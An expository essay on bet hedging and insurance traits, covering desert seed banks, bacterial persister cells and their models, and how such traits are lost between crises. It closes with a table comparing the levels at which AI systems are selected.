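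The researchers then calculated how each population would have grown if every seed had germinated at once. Average yearly growth and its variance would both have been higher in all 20 populations, as the theory of bet hedging requires. But the seed bank increased long-run growth in only seven populations, all of which had at least one year in which the plants failed to reproduce or no seedling in the plots survived. In six others, some dormancy would have helped, but the plants had more than the best amount. In the remaining seven, the best strategy was for every seed to germinate.

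The calculated best fractions were often two to five times the observed ones and did not correlate with them. Populations with riskier conditions did not have clearly more dormancy. Siegmund and colleagues conclude that bet hedging alone does not explain how these plants germinate.

The conclusion is sound for the model they tested, which, like Cohen's, leaves out competition. The Sonoran predictions made without competition were also too high, so competition probably explains part of the gap. It would not obviously explain why the observed fractions are unrelated to risk, though. Those fractions all lay between about 0.1 and 0.3, which makes any relationship harder to detect than among the Sonoran species, whose fractions ranged from about 0.1 to 0.8 in Venable's comparison.

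Fifteen years may also be too short a record. If a population fails completely once in 30 years on average, a 15-year study has about a 60% chance of containing no failure, and the calculation would then tend to make dormancy look useless. The study period did include a severe drought, so it was not unusually easy for the plants. Rainfall significantly affected reproductive success in only one of the 20 populations, which suggests that herbivores, pollinators or other factors besides drought are among the important risks in these places.

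*Clarkia* germination also varies with rainfall, and three years of data from buried seeds were too few to measure how well that response predicts a good season. Siegmund and colleagues expect that bet hedging and plasticity together explain the pattern, as they seem to in the Sonoran Desert.

### When the rain itself declines

A seed bank protects a population against variation between years, but it is much less useful when most years get worse. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes a later study by Cuello, the same colleagues and Venable, which used 30 years of data on ten Sonoran species to model how the plants would fare under predicted future rainfall. The model let each species switch immediately to the best germination strategy for the new conditions, which is more favourable to the plants than real evolution would be.

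Every species became less abundant under the predicted rainfall. Lower average rainfall did more damage than less reliable rainfall, and the new germination strategies gave only a small advantage, and only to some species. The species that coped best often had dormant seeds that survived at a high rate. Changing the fraction of seeds that stay dormant does little for a plant whose seeds die in the soil, or whose seedlings rarely have a good year to grow in.

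## Bacterial persister cells

Persister cells survive antibiotics because they are growing very slowly or not at all during treatment, much as dormant seeds survive a drought. Ampicillin, a relative of penicillin, kills mainly growing cells, so a persister can outlast the dose and start growing again once the drug is gone. According to *Extreme Antibiotic Persistence via Heterogeneity-Generating Mutations Targeting Translation*, researchers have observed persistence in almost 30 species of bacteria and in several fungi. Persisters make up from 0.001% of a population to nearly all of it, with the highest shares in cultures that have stopped growing.

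Persistence differs from resistance, which is an inherited change that lets a bacterium grow while the drug is present, as long as the concentration is not too high. Microbiologists measure resistance by the lowest concentration that stops growth. Persisters do not raise that concentration, and their descendants are as easy to kill as their ancestors were. *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) uses the term tolerance for the ability to survive treatment even at high concentrations. A whole population can be tolerant and die slowly, whereas persistence is limited to a minority of cells.

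### The two-phase killing curve

If every cell in a culture had the same chance of dying in each minute, the number of survivors would fall by a constant proportion per minute, and on a logarithmic scale the graph would be a straight line. With persisters, the line falls steeply at first and then bends into a much shallower slope. Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004), in *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch*, measured both slopes in a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that produces unusually many persisters. Under ampicillin, the number of normal cells fell to about 37% every 25 minutes, while the number of persisters took about six hours to fall by the same proportion. If a fraction *f* of the cells are persisters, the share still alive after time *t* is

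(1 − *f*)e^(−*t*/25 min) + *f*e^(−*t*/6 h)

Suppose *f* is 1%. After two hours of treatment, about 1.5% of the culture is alive, and about half of the survivors are normal cells. After five hours, 0.4% is alive, and nearly all the survivors are persisters. Without persisters, only about six cells in a million would be alive by then. A researcher can estimate *f* by extending the shallow part of the graph back to the start of treatment.

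The Irish physician Joseph Bigger described bacterial persistence in 1944. He treated a suspension of staphylococci with penicillin and found that a few cells survived and could start a new culture. When he treated the new culture, penicillin again killed nearly all of it. If the survivors had been resistant mutants, much more of the second culture would have survived. Bigger called the survivors persisters. Later researchers repeated the test with full killing curves. *Phenotypic Plasticity, Bet-Hedging, and Androgen Independence in Prostate Cancer* explains that a population regrown from persisters gives a curve much like the original one.

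Bigger's test shows that the survivors' advantage is not inherited. It does not show whether they were dormant before the drug arrived or became dormant because of it. Denis Mitchison, who began studying persistence in tuberculosis in the 1950s, told Genome Biology (2004) that referees had turned down his grant proposals because they believed that contact with the drug produced persisters.

### Survivors filmed before the dose

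Balaban and colleagues settled the question for two mutant strains by filming single cells. They trapped bacteria in narrow grooves under a transparent membrane, so that each cell's descendants formed a line whose length showed how fast they were growing. They let the cells divide, added ampicillin for about five hours, washed it out and waited to see which cells grew again. Then they traced the survivors back through the recording.

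In a strain with the *hipA7* mutation, the survivors were not growing even before exposure to the drug. They were often close to cells that died, so sheltered spots in the device did not explain their survival. These persisters had formed when the previous culture ran out of food. After a transfer to fresh food, most cells began to grow within about 40 minutes, while the persisters took about 14 hours on average. Balaban and colleagues called these cells type I persisters.

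Another mutant, *hipQ*, produced a different kind of persister, called type II. These cells arose continuously during growth, and they grew and divided about ten times more slowly than normal cells. Their descendants also grew slowly for several generations before switching back to normal growth.

Ordinary *E. coli* seemed to produce both types, but the evidence is less direct. It has less than a thousandth as many persisters as the *hipA7* strain, too few to find easily under a microscope, so the team inferred both types from killing curves and cell counts. They could not exclude further types. They also noted that a cell's survival might depend partly on its response to the drug, even though the differences in growth existed before exposure.

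Type II persisters closely fit diversified bet hedging, because one genotype produces them without an external signal. Type I persisters are partly a plastic response, because starvation triggers them. However, only some starved cells become persisters, and the trigger is a lack of food rather than exposure to antibiotics.

### A model with two states

Kussell, Kishony and colleagues (2005), in *Bacterial Persistence*, modelled the switch as an "insurance policy" against antibiotics, paid for by the slower growth of persisters in good conditions. A simplified version, in which persisters neither grow nor die, shows how the policy works. Let *n* be the number of normal cells and *p* the number of persisters. Normal cells multiply at rate μ and become persisters at rate *a*, and persisters return to normal at rate *b*. While there is food and no drug,

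d*n*/d*t* = (μ − *a*)*n* + *bp*

d*p*/d*t* = *an* − *bp*

During a dose, normal cells die at some rate *k*, so −*k* replaces μ. Suppose good conditions last for a time *T* and each dose for a time *D*, and both are long. If switching is rare and the drug kills normal cells almost at once, switching affects the population's growth over one cycle in four ways.

1. In good conditions, the normal cells lose members to dormancy at rate *a*, which lowers the logarithm of the population by about *aT*.
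2. The share of persisters settles at about *a*/μ. Only this share survives the start of the dose, which adds ln(*a*/μ), a large negative number.
3. During the dose, persisters that return to normal die, which costs *bD*.
4. After the dose, the survivors have to wake before they can multiply. Slow waking delays the recovery, which adds ln(*b*/μ).

The terms that contain *a*, −*aT* + ln *a*, have their highest sum when *a* = 1/*T*. Likewise, −*bD* + ln *b* is highest when *b* = 1/*D*. At these rates, a normal cell waits on average for the length of a good period before it becomes a persister, and a persister waits on average for the length of a dose before it wakes. In this approximation, the growth and death rates of normal cells don't affect the best switching rates, but they do determine how much switching helps.

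Suppose cells double every 30 minutes, a five-hour dose follows every 100 hours of growth, and the drug kills normal cells at the rate Balaban and colleagues measured. The best switching rates are then about 0.01 per hour into dormancy and 0.2 per hour out of it. The table compares four strains that wake at the same rate, with normal cells dying gradually rather than at once.

| Rate of switching to dormancy, per hour | Persisters before the dose | Growth over one cycle, relative to the 0.01 strain |
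|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/60 |
| 0.001 | 0.06% | about 1/4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 6% | about 1/230 |

The strain that switches ten times too often does worse than the strain that never switches. It loses growth to dormancy for 100 hours, and once a few per cent of its cells are persisters, extra persisters add little to the logarithm of the number of survivors.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far apart doses would be for ordinary *E. coli* if selection had tuned its switching. If one cell in 100,000 is a persister, that share is optimal in the model when doses come about 144,000 generations apart, or eight years of uninterrupted growth at this speed. Real bacteria spend much of their time starving, so the figure suggests little more than that a very small persister share suits a very rare crisis.

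### When it is better not to diversify

Bacteria gain nothing from diversifying in constant conditions, as *Stochastic Gene Expression in Fluctuating Environments* points out, just as seeds gain nothing from waiting when every year is good. Diversifying does not always help in changing conditions either. In the example above, if the dose lasts two hours instead of five, about 0.8% of normal cells survive, and the strain that never switches grows faster than one that switches at the matching rates.

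Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2018), in *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments*, worked out the limits exactly for a simpler model, in which each generation meets one of two conditions at random and conditions have no memory. Let *w*₁ be a persister's growth in an ordinary generation relative to a normal cell's, and *w*₂ a normal cell's growth during a dose relative to a persister's. Producing any persisters is worthwhile only if the chance of a dose in a given generation is above

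*w*₂(1 − *w*₁)/(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)

and every cell should be a persister if the chance is above

(1 − *w*₁)/(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)

If normal cells double while persisters do not divide, *w*₁ is 0.5. With a drug that leaves one normal cell in a thousand alive, persisters are worthwhile if a dose comes more often than once in about 2,000 generations. With a weaker drug that spares one in ten, doses must come more often than once in 19 generations. Between the lower and upper limits on dose frequency, the best share of persisters rises linearly with frequency from none to all.

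These formulas also apply to the running example of the plain and insured types. A genotype that produces both types does better than either type alone only if crises come between once in 18 years and once in 141 years. If crises are rarer, the best genotype produces only plain individuals, and if they are more frequent, it produces only insured ones.

Bacteria could also sense the drug and go dormant only when it arrives. If the response is fast enough, this removes the need for persisters, but the cells have to maintain the sensor all the time. In the example with a dose every 100 hours, the drug and the switching together reduce the strain's growth by about 6%, so a perfect sensor that slowed growth by 1% would be better. With 1,000 hours between doses, the reduction is only about 0.7%, and the same sensor would be worse than random switching. Rare crises therefore favour random switching,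 if they are severe enough for persisters to be worth having.

### Evolution under repeated doses

The model predicts that dormancy should last about as long as the dose. In *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations*, Fridman and colleagues tested whether *E. coli* would evolve this way. They exposed the bacteria to ampicillin, at concentrations far above those that stop growth, for three, five or eight hours. They then washed the drug out and let the survivors grow in fresh medium for the rest of a 23-hour cycle. They repeated the cycle at least eight to ten times, with two populations for each dose length.

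The bacteria evolved a longer lag, the time a dormant cell takes to start growing after it reaches fresh food. The average lag came to match the length of the dose, and Akst, in *Evolving Antibiotic Tolerance*, describes it as just longer than each treatment. Survival improved a hundredfold, according to *Researchers find bacteria able to change dormancy time to withstand antibiotic drugs* (2014). LabMedica's *Bacterial populations rapidly evolve a time linked tolerance to antibiotics* reports that the bacteria did not become more resistant, and that the mutations responsible for the longer lag spread to every member of the evolved populations. *Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment* counts eight mutations across the evolved strains. Reversing three of them restored the ancestral lag, which is strong evidence that these mutations caused the change.

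The match arises because a cell that wakes an hour before the drug is gone will probably die, while one that wakes an hour late survives but has fewer descendants. If cells double every 30 minutes, it will have only a quarter as many as a cell that woke on time.

However, the experiment is a weak test of bet hedging. Every cycle included a dose of the same length, so a genotype whose cells all waited just long enough would do best, without producing a mixture. Most of the population became slow to wake, which is closer to tolerance than to persistence. To test bet hedging, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the dose unpredictably or leave it out of many cycles.

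Van den Bergh and colleagues (2016) found that persistence varied with how often the drug was given. *The Effect of the Gallbladder Environment during Chronic Infection* similarly summarises earlier work as showing that persistence adjusts rapidly to the frequency of treatment. These findings are closer to the model's prediction that *a*, the rate at which normal cells become dormant, should rise as the interval between doses shortens.

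In the gallbladder study's own experiment, researchers grew *Salmonella* in biofilms, layers of cells attached to a surface, and treated them five times with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The share of persisters in *S.* Typhimurium rose from 6.5% to 57.7% in rich medium but fell from 8.6% to 3.8% in bile, which fills the gallbladder, where the bacteria can live for years. The researchers had not expected the fall and suggest that fresh bile and repeated antibiotic together were a very harsh treatment for the whole population.

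Whether persistence evolves also depends on the antibiotic dose and on how many cells survive it. *Antibiotic dose and nutrient availability differentially drive the evolution of antibiotic resistance* combined large-scale experimental evolution with a mathematical model. At low concentrations, resistance mostly evolved independently of persistence. At higher doses, persistence mutants often appeared before resistance or at the same time, and kept the population alive while resistance evolved. Windels, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence*, studied what happens when only a small sample of a population founds the next one. A mutant that produces more persisters is rare at first, so a small sample can easily leave it out, even if the mutation would have been useful at the next dose.

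### Why persisters cost so little

*When to wake up?* notes that single-cell measurements show many more very late wakers than a bell curve would predict, even though the shortest possible lag would seem best for the bacteria. Cells that wake first have a head start over those with a long lag.

*Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (2020) reports, from measurements of starved *E. coli*, that a population's recovery depends mainly on the cells that wake first, since their descendants multiply exponentially and soon outnumber the rest. Late wakers barely slow the recovery, but they protect the population against antibiotics. Suppose that 99% of cells wake at once and 1% wake many hours later. The early cells start out 1% fewer than if all had woken together, and at a doubling time of 30 minutes they make up that difference in about 26 seconds. A genotype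 that produces a few late wakers therefore loses almost no growth. If every cell waited, as in Fridman's evolved strains, the population would lose the whole waiting time whenever the drug did not come.

### Evolved hedge or accident

Persistence lowers fitness only slightly, which makes it harder to tell why persisters exist. Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, describe the two main possibilities. Persistence may be a bet-hedging strategy, or it may be an unavoidable minimum of "cellular errors" that lock some cells in a state of low activity. Bruce Levin, a population biologist at Emory University, and his colleagues have argued for the second, on the grounds that some cells in any culture grow badly and are therefore hard to kill with drugs that target growth.

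Some evidence fits well with the view that persistence is an accident. Johnson and Levin (2013), in *Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus*, exposed staphylococci to four antibiotics and found that the level of persistence varied with the drug and its concentration, and varied considerably between independent cultures. If persistence came from a single dedicated dormant state that protected cells from every drug, the results should have been more consistent. Johnson and Levin also cite studies of *E. coli* in which ciprofloxacin itself seemed to help produce persisters, so at least some cells may become dormant because of the drug.

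*Bacterial Persister Cells as Evolutionary Catalysts of Antibiotic Resistance* lists several proposed mechanisms by which cells become dormant. One involves toxin–antitoxin systems, which are pairs of genes that make a protein able to stop growth and another that neutralises it. Another is the stringent response, in which starved cells make a signalling molecule that slows growth. Others are reduced energy production, changes to the ribosomes that build proteins, and general stress responses. A cell could enter several of these states by malfunction, as Levin's view would suggest, but persistence could also have evolved through selection acting on whatever means of stopping growth were available.

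Supporters of bet hedging can point out that mutations change the share of persisters, so selection has something to act on, and that this share changes quickly when researchers give repeated antibiotic doses. Balaban and colleagues also note that the *hipA7* mutation, which is in the gene for one of the growth-stopping toxins, raises survival under many other stresses, so the crises that favoured persisters need not have involved antibiotics.

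Neither point settles whether selection set the level of persistence in wild bacteria. A mutation that damages a cell's machinery will also produce more dormant cells, whether or not selection had set the earlier level. One of the genes that changed in Fridman's strains, *metG*, codes for an enzyme that cells need to make proteins. A defect in that enzyme could plausibly be an error that became useful only because the drug came every day. The experiments do show that selection can raise persistence.

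The two explanations are also compatible. The amounts of a toxin and its antitoxin vary by chance in every cell, and a cell with too much free toxin stops growing. This is an error in that cell, but how often it happens depends on how much antitoxin the genes normally produce, which selection can change. Dormancy may have begun as an accident, and selection may later have adjusted how often it occurs. On the present evidence, this seems more plausible than either a switch that evolved to protect against antibiotics or an error rate that selection has never affected.

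Gardner, West and Griffin (2007) suggest in *Is Bacterial Persistence a Social Trait?* that persistence may also benefit a cell's neighbours, which are often its close relatives. A cell that grows slowly leaves them more food. Their model predicts more persistence when the cells in a group are related and when resources are scarce. If they are right, selection could favour some dormancy even without crises, and a persister share higher than bet hedging predicts would not be evidence against adaptation.

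Recent work has made more progress on the consequences of persistence than on its origin. *Bacterial Persistence Modulates the Speed, Magnitude, and Onset of Antibiotic Resistance Evolution* combined models with experimental data on *E. coli*. High persistence protected mutations of small effect from the drug and let them establish slowly, while low persistence favoured rare mutations of large effect. The review of persisters and resistance still lists as unresolved whether persistence is a by-product or an evolved hedge.

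Growing bacteria for a long time without antibiotics should help distinguish the two explanations, because persisters should become rarer if they are a hedge but not if they result from unavoidable errors. But when one cell in 100,000 is a persister, the population grows only about one part in 100,000 more slowly. A strain without persisters would need about 100,000 generations to double its numbers relative to the original strain, so a stable share of persisters over a shorter period would fit either explanation.

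## How insurance traits are lost between crises

Many insurance traits reduce growth more than bacterial persistence does. In the running example, the insured type multiplies by 5% less than the plain type in every ordinary year, and crises come one year in 20 on average. Whether the insured type survives the quiet years depends on how long they last and on what happens to it as its share shrinks.

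### Windows of limited length

The plain type does better in every window without a crisis, which is about 60% of ten-year windows. The share stays above half for windows of up to 13 years. In general, a window is more likely than not to contain no crisis if it is shorter than about 70% of the average interval between crises.

The insured type's chances don't rise steadily with the length of the window, because one crisis cancels only about 40 ordinary years of the plain type's gains. The insured type needs one crisis to come out ahead in a 41-year window, but two in a 42-year window. The table assumes that the types start in equal numbers.

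| Length of window, in years | Chance that the plain type finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 41 | 12% |
| 42 | 37% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 3% |

The jump at 42 years comes from counting only which type is ahead. If a 42-year window contains exactly one crisis, the plain type wins by about 2%, and that counts as much as a win by a factor of eight.

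Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, studied contests between two lineages over a limited number of generations. The strategy most likely to finish ahead of a particular rival depends on the rival and on the length of the contest, so it need not be the one with the highest long-run growth. But when each lineage's starting size varied at random, the strategy with the highest long-run growth was the only one that was a best reply to itself, meaning that no other strategy did better against it. This held however short the contest was.

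Random starting sizes make narrow wins unreliable. In the running example, the genotype with the highest long-run growth produces about 86% insured offspring. It finishes a ten-year window ahead of the plain type only 40% of the time if the two start level, but about 56% of the time if each lineage starts at a size drawn evenly between zero and twice the average. The random sizes help it because its losses in quiet decades are small enough that a lucky start can often reverse them, while its wins in other decades are large.

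### Shifting shares and winner-take-all selection

If the insured type starts as half the population, natural selection lowers its share to 26% over 20 ordinary years, then raises it to 74% in a single crisis year. The crisis can raise the share whenever it comes, as long as some insured individuals are still alive.

Winner-take-all selection keeps only the best scorer of each window, so the first crisis-free window removes the insured type permanently. A window with a crisis removes the plain type, but that type is much more likely to come back, because mutations that break a protective trait are usually far more common than mutations that build one. If plain mutants keep appearing, the insured type has to win every window to survive. With ten-year windows, it has a 40% chance of surviving the first window and about a 1% chance of surviving five. If selection shifted the types' shares instead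 of keeping only the winner, the insured type would have a 72% chance of being the more common type after the same 50 years.

Lengthening the windows delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. With 41-year windows, the insured type would last about eight windows on average, or roughly 340 years. Keeping more of the losing types also helps. A rule that discarded only types with less than a tenth of the leading type's numbers would keep the insured type through 44 quiet years in a row.

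### How long the loss takes

Shifting shares can also remove a trait if the quiet lasts long enough. From an equal start, the last insured individual disappears after roughly

ln *N* / *c*

generations, where *N* is the population size and *c* is the cost per generation on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.0513 in the running example. That gives about 135 years for a population of 1,000 and about 270 for a population of a million. The chance of 135 years without a crisis is only about one in 1,000, so at this crisis frequency the insured type would rarely disappear in this way. If the plain type starts as a single mutant, it needs about as long again to reach half the population.

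A trait can decay even if it costs nothing. Mutations damage the genes behind it, and until a crisis comes, individuals with the damaged versions reproduce as well as anyone else. Masel, King and Maughan (2007), in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, modelled this decay together with selection against the cost. In their model, *m* is the rate at which mutations disable the trait and *s* is the advantage of losing it. The expected time to loss rises only with the logarithm of *N* and depends mainly on the term

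1/(*m* + *s*/2)

The two processes contribute equally to this term when *s* is twice *m*. If mutations disable the trait in one birth in a million, selection contributes as much as mutation when the trait lowers fitness by two parts in a million. So if a trait lowers fitness by a measurable amount, selection should cause most of the loss once mutation has produced the first individuals without the trait.

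Drift can also remove insurance traits when crises are very rare. Wagner (2003), in *Risk management in biological evolution*, complained that biology had almost no theory of risks so rare that an individual may never meet one, although economics had a well-developed theory of them. King and Masel (2007), in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios*, asked when selection is strong enough for hedging against such risks to evolve in a finite population. They estimated that for selection to favour hedging by a ratio of at least *R*, the population size times the hedgers' advantage in the rare environment must exceed about log *R*, and the population size times the frequency of that environment must exceed about √*R*.

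If *R* is 100 and the rare environment comes once in 20 generations, the second condition requires a population of more than 200. If it comes once in 10,000 generations, the population must exceed 100,000. In a smaller population, drift will often eliminate one type before the rare environment returns. *R* must also be well above 1 for the outcome to be at all dependable. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites Weissman and colleagues, who found that the type with the lower geometric mean becomes more likely to win in populations of about 100 when the two means differ by about 0.01.

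### When selection favours the riskier strategy

Insurance traits can be lost even while crises keep coming, if one kind of crisis repeats for a long time. Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with two forms that differed only in which disasters killed them. Each genotype had a fixed probability that an offspring would differ in form from its parent. In each time step, a disaster had a 10% chance of striking and killing every organism of one form. About a tenth of the survivors then died at random, and the rest reproduced until the population was back to 1,000.

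Libby and Ratcliff varied the chance that a disaster would strike the same form as the previous one. When that chance was 99%, disasters struck the same form 100 times in a row on average, over about 1,000 time steps. A genotype that switched form in 1% of births always went extinct within 100,000 steps if it was on its own. It had about 100 births in a step without a disaster, so it produced only about one organism of the rarer form, and eventually a disaster struck the common form when none of the rarer form were alive. Genotypes that switched in at least 10% of births rarely died out.

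The order reversed when the genotypes competed. During a long run of disasters that strike form A, a genotype that keeps producing A offspring loses nearly all of them and is outcompeted by one that doesn't. The 1% switcher beat all its rivals in at most a tenth of the time it would have taken to die out on its own. When the switching rate could mutate, all 1,000 simulated populations evolved towards 1% switching and then went extinct. When each disaster was equally likely to strike either form, the populations evolved towards switching at nearly every birth, and only six of the 1,000 died out.

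Fast switching is the insurance trait here because it lowers success while one kind of disaster repeats but saves the lineage when the kind changes. Selection removes it only if disasters of one kind come in long runs, a limit on population size makes one genotype's gain another's loss, and the competition finishes before the disasters change. When Libby and Ratcliff cut background deaths to a hundredth of the usual rate, competition took longer than the wait for a change, and the fast switcher won.

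*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* reports a seemingly opposite result for small populations. Its model has a fast-growing form that dies quickly in harsh periods and a slow-growing form that mostly survives them. Long-run growth is highest when about 80% of offspring are of the fast form, while the risk of extinction is lowest when almost none are. Simulated populations of 100 evolved to a percentage between these two, giving up some growth for a lower risk of extinction. Larger populations moved towards 80%, because their risk of extinction is so low that only growth matters.

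The difference comes partly from how the two sets of simulations treat extinction. Libby and Ratcliff treated it as final. The other model restarts after each extinction and averages over all the runs joined together. Small populations look cautious in that model partly because populations with reckless strategies die early and contribute little to the average. This is selection between populations, and it can't protect a trait in a single isolated population.

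### Spores lost in laboratory cultures

Laboratory bacteria provide the clearest observed cases of loss. When food runs short, soil bacteria of the genus *Bacillus* can form spores, dormant cells that survive heat, drying and years of starvation. Making a spore takes a lot of energy, and a cell can't reverse the process once it has started. When microbiologists maintain a culture by moving a little of it to fresh medium every day or so, they favor cells that keep growing until the food is gone.

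*Genomic Signatures of Strain Selection and Enhancement in Bacillus atrophaeus var. globigii* compared laboratory lineages of a species that weapons researchers once used as a stand-in for more dangerous bacteria. Nine of the lineages' 38 mutations were in genes that control spore formation or the related halt in growth. In the close relative *Bacillus subtilis*, fewer than 5% of genes have any regulatory role, so only about two of the 38 would be expected there by chance. The excess suggests that selection favoured these mutations. Investigators of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States also found mutants that could not form spores, and laboratory growth is a likely cause of these too.

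Insurance traits can begin to decline within days. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, moved replicate cultures to fresh medium 11 times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling, and the replicates changed in similar ways. Random decay of unused genes would take far longer, so selection must have caused much of the change, together with the cells' direct response to the regular supply of food.

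Random decay does seem to explain some slower losses. In 2007 Heather Maughan and colleagues analysed five populations of *B. subtilis* that they had grown for 6,000 generations in conditions where spores were useless. Mutation alone was enough to explain the loss of spore formation in four of the populations, and they found evidence that selection had contributed in only one. The result plausibly differs from Sagarin's cultures because well-fed cells leave the genes for spore formation switched off, so keeping those genes puts them at little disadvantage.

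Keeping the genes still takes a little energy, because a cell has to copy their DNA every time it divides. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* suggests that this may be enough for selection to favour deleting them. Wild relatives of *Bacillus* have also lost spore formation many times, and the paper leaves open how much selection and random decay each contributed to those losses.

Insurance traits are not always lost between crises. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes earlier work in which a strain of *B. subtilis* grown for a long time in rich medium lost the ability to form spores and became fitter in the laboratory. In the paper's own experiment, also in rich medium, the bacteria kept this ability. One mutation made them less efficient at forming spores in a medium that imitates conditions in a host, but made no detectable difference in the medium where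 they had evolved.

### Dormancy in cereals

Cereal crops have lost much of the seed dormancy of their wild ancestors because farmers take next year's seed from the plants that are ready at harvest. A grain that stays dormant through the growing season adds nothing to that harvest, so the evaluation window is a single season. If two types each made up half of a crop, and a quarter of the first type's grains failed to sprout on time while all of the second type's grains sprouted, the first type would fall to about 5% of the crop after ten seasons.

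Geneticists have traced part of this change to individual genes. In rice, the gene *Sdr4* promotes dormancy, and cultivated japonica rice carries a weaker version. In barley, the genes *Qsd1* and *MKK3* affect how long the grain stays dormant. *Qsd1* codes for an enzyme that processes the amino acid alanine. *MKK3* codes for a signalling protein, and a less active version makes the grain more dormant.

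Losing dormancy becomes expensive when it rains just before harvest, because ripe grain that is no longer dormant can sprout on the plant. Sprouting grain makes alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks starch down into sugars, so its flour makes sticky dough and poor bread. Farmers may have to sell the grain as animal feed. Sprouted barley is also of little use to maltsters, who need grain that germinates evenly when wetted.

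The more dormant version of *MKK3* is more common in barley from East Asia, where rain often falls around harvest, than in barley from other regions. Growers seem to have kept or regained some dormancy where wet harvests were frequent enough. Modern breeders aim for grain that stays dormant until it is harvested but sprouts promptly at the next sowing.

### What slows the loss

A small fitness disadvantage does more than a large population to preserve a trait. By the formula above, a population of a million would take about 14,000 generations to lose a trait that lowers fitness by 0.1% per generation. *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga* describes lineages that lived for 400 generations in stable or fluctuating conditions. In one stable environment, plasticity stayed the same in 12 of 16 lineages and rose in the other four. At a constant high level of carbon dioxide, it fell in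 10 of 16, but the researchers suspected that poor growth in the ancestors explained at least part of the apparent fall. If plasticity lowers these algae's fitness when they don't need it, the effect seems too small to remove it in 400 generations.

Dividing a population helps preserve an insurance trait only if the parts meet their crises at different times. Masel, King and Maughan found that the number of subpopulations made little difference to how long a trait lasted while conditions stayed the same everywhere. In Libby and Ratcliff's simulations, disasters struck each subpopulation separately. The 1% switchers always died out in isolation, but they survived for the full 100,000 steps when there were at least two subpopulations. Migration by one organism in 100,000 per time step was enough, because survivors elsewhere could repopulate a place after an extinction.

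However, migration saved the risky strategy along with the population. When one organism in 1,000 migrated per step, most winning genotypes switched form in less than 1% of births, but no genotype that switched so rarely won when only one in 100,000 migrated. Hedging may do better when organisms move into empty territory. *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations* (Villa Martín, Muñoz and Pigolotti, 2019) reports models in which hedging was more beneficial in populations spreading into new and variable places than in well-mixed ones.

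Dormant reserves slow selection because a trait that reduces seed production affects only the new seeds. In the desert annual *Evax multicaulis*, about 91% of the seeds in the soil don't germinate in a given year, and 83% of those survive. If the population is steady, about three quarters of the seeds are old. A trait that cut seed production by 5% would reduce its carriers' growth by only about 1.2% a year, and would take roughly four times as long to disappear as it would without a reserve. In *Monoptilon bellioides*, where most seeds germinate and few of the rest survive, the reduction would be about 4.6%. A reserve also carries types without the trait through a crisis, which slows the recovery of the insured type.

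Slow adaptation can preserve traits in a similar way. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, modelled environments that last longer than a generation, so that no individual benefits from being able to adjust. Plasticity could still evolve in their model, as a by-product of inefficient short-term selection. A population that adapts quickly to its current conditions loses what it needed in the previous ones, while one that adapts slowly is still partly suited to earlier conditions when they return.

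A trait can also last because its genes have another useful function. If every mutation that removed the insured type's protection also slowed its growth by more than 5%, the plain type would never gain an advantage. Simons suggested in 2002 that bet hedging can persist only if something constrains adaptation in the short term, and researchers later tested the idea with yeast. They started eight lines from a heat-tolerant strain and gave them a severe heat shock about every 8 generations for about 100 generations, then moved them to a second regime with a shock about every 50 generations. *Data from* describes how they then grew lines from the end of each regime without heat shocks for 150 generations and measured how many cells survived 75 minutes at 54 °C.

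In *Using experimental evolution to understand the persistence of bet-hedging traits*, Raghu reports that the lines from the second regime kept their heat tolerance, while those from the first lost it within 150 generations. Raghu interprets this as evidence that rare shocks had favoured lines that were less able to adapt to mild conditions. But the lines from the second regime had been through both regimes, so their longer history of heat shocks could also explain the result. An experiment that gave two sets of lines the same number of shocks at different intervals would separate the two explanations. Identifying the mutations responsible would also help, because the link between heat tolerance and growth is so far an inference from how long the tolerance lasted.

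## How AI systems are selected, and which of their traits resemble insurance

Most current AI systems depend on a language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers use a training program to adjust these numbers, then compare the resulting versions and keep some. Once models are in use, customers also choose between them. The table lists four levels at which this selection happens.

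| Level | What successors inherit | Basis of the score | Evaluation window | Fate of the losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates and checkpoints | Parameters | Error on examples, or a reward | A batch of examples, or a set of test questions | Updates overwrite old parameters; developers can store checkpoints |
| Agents that rewrite themselves | Code, instructions, tools, memory | Tasks solved | Up to a few hundred tasks, or part of one run | An archive, in some systems |
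| A developer's choice of release | Parameters, data, training methods | Benchmarks, safety tests, user trials | Days or weeks | Storage; a developer can restore them |
| Users' choice | Modified copies, or indirect influence on the next model | Usefulness, price, enjoyment | One conversation to several months | Downloaded copies persist; companies switch off others |

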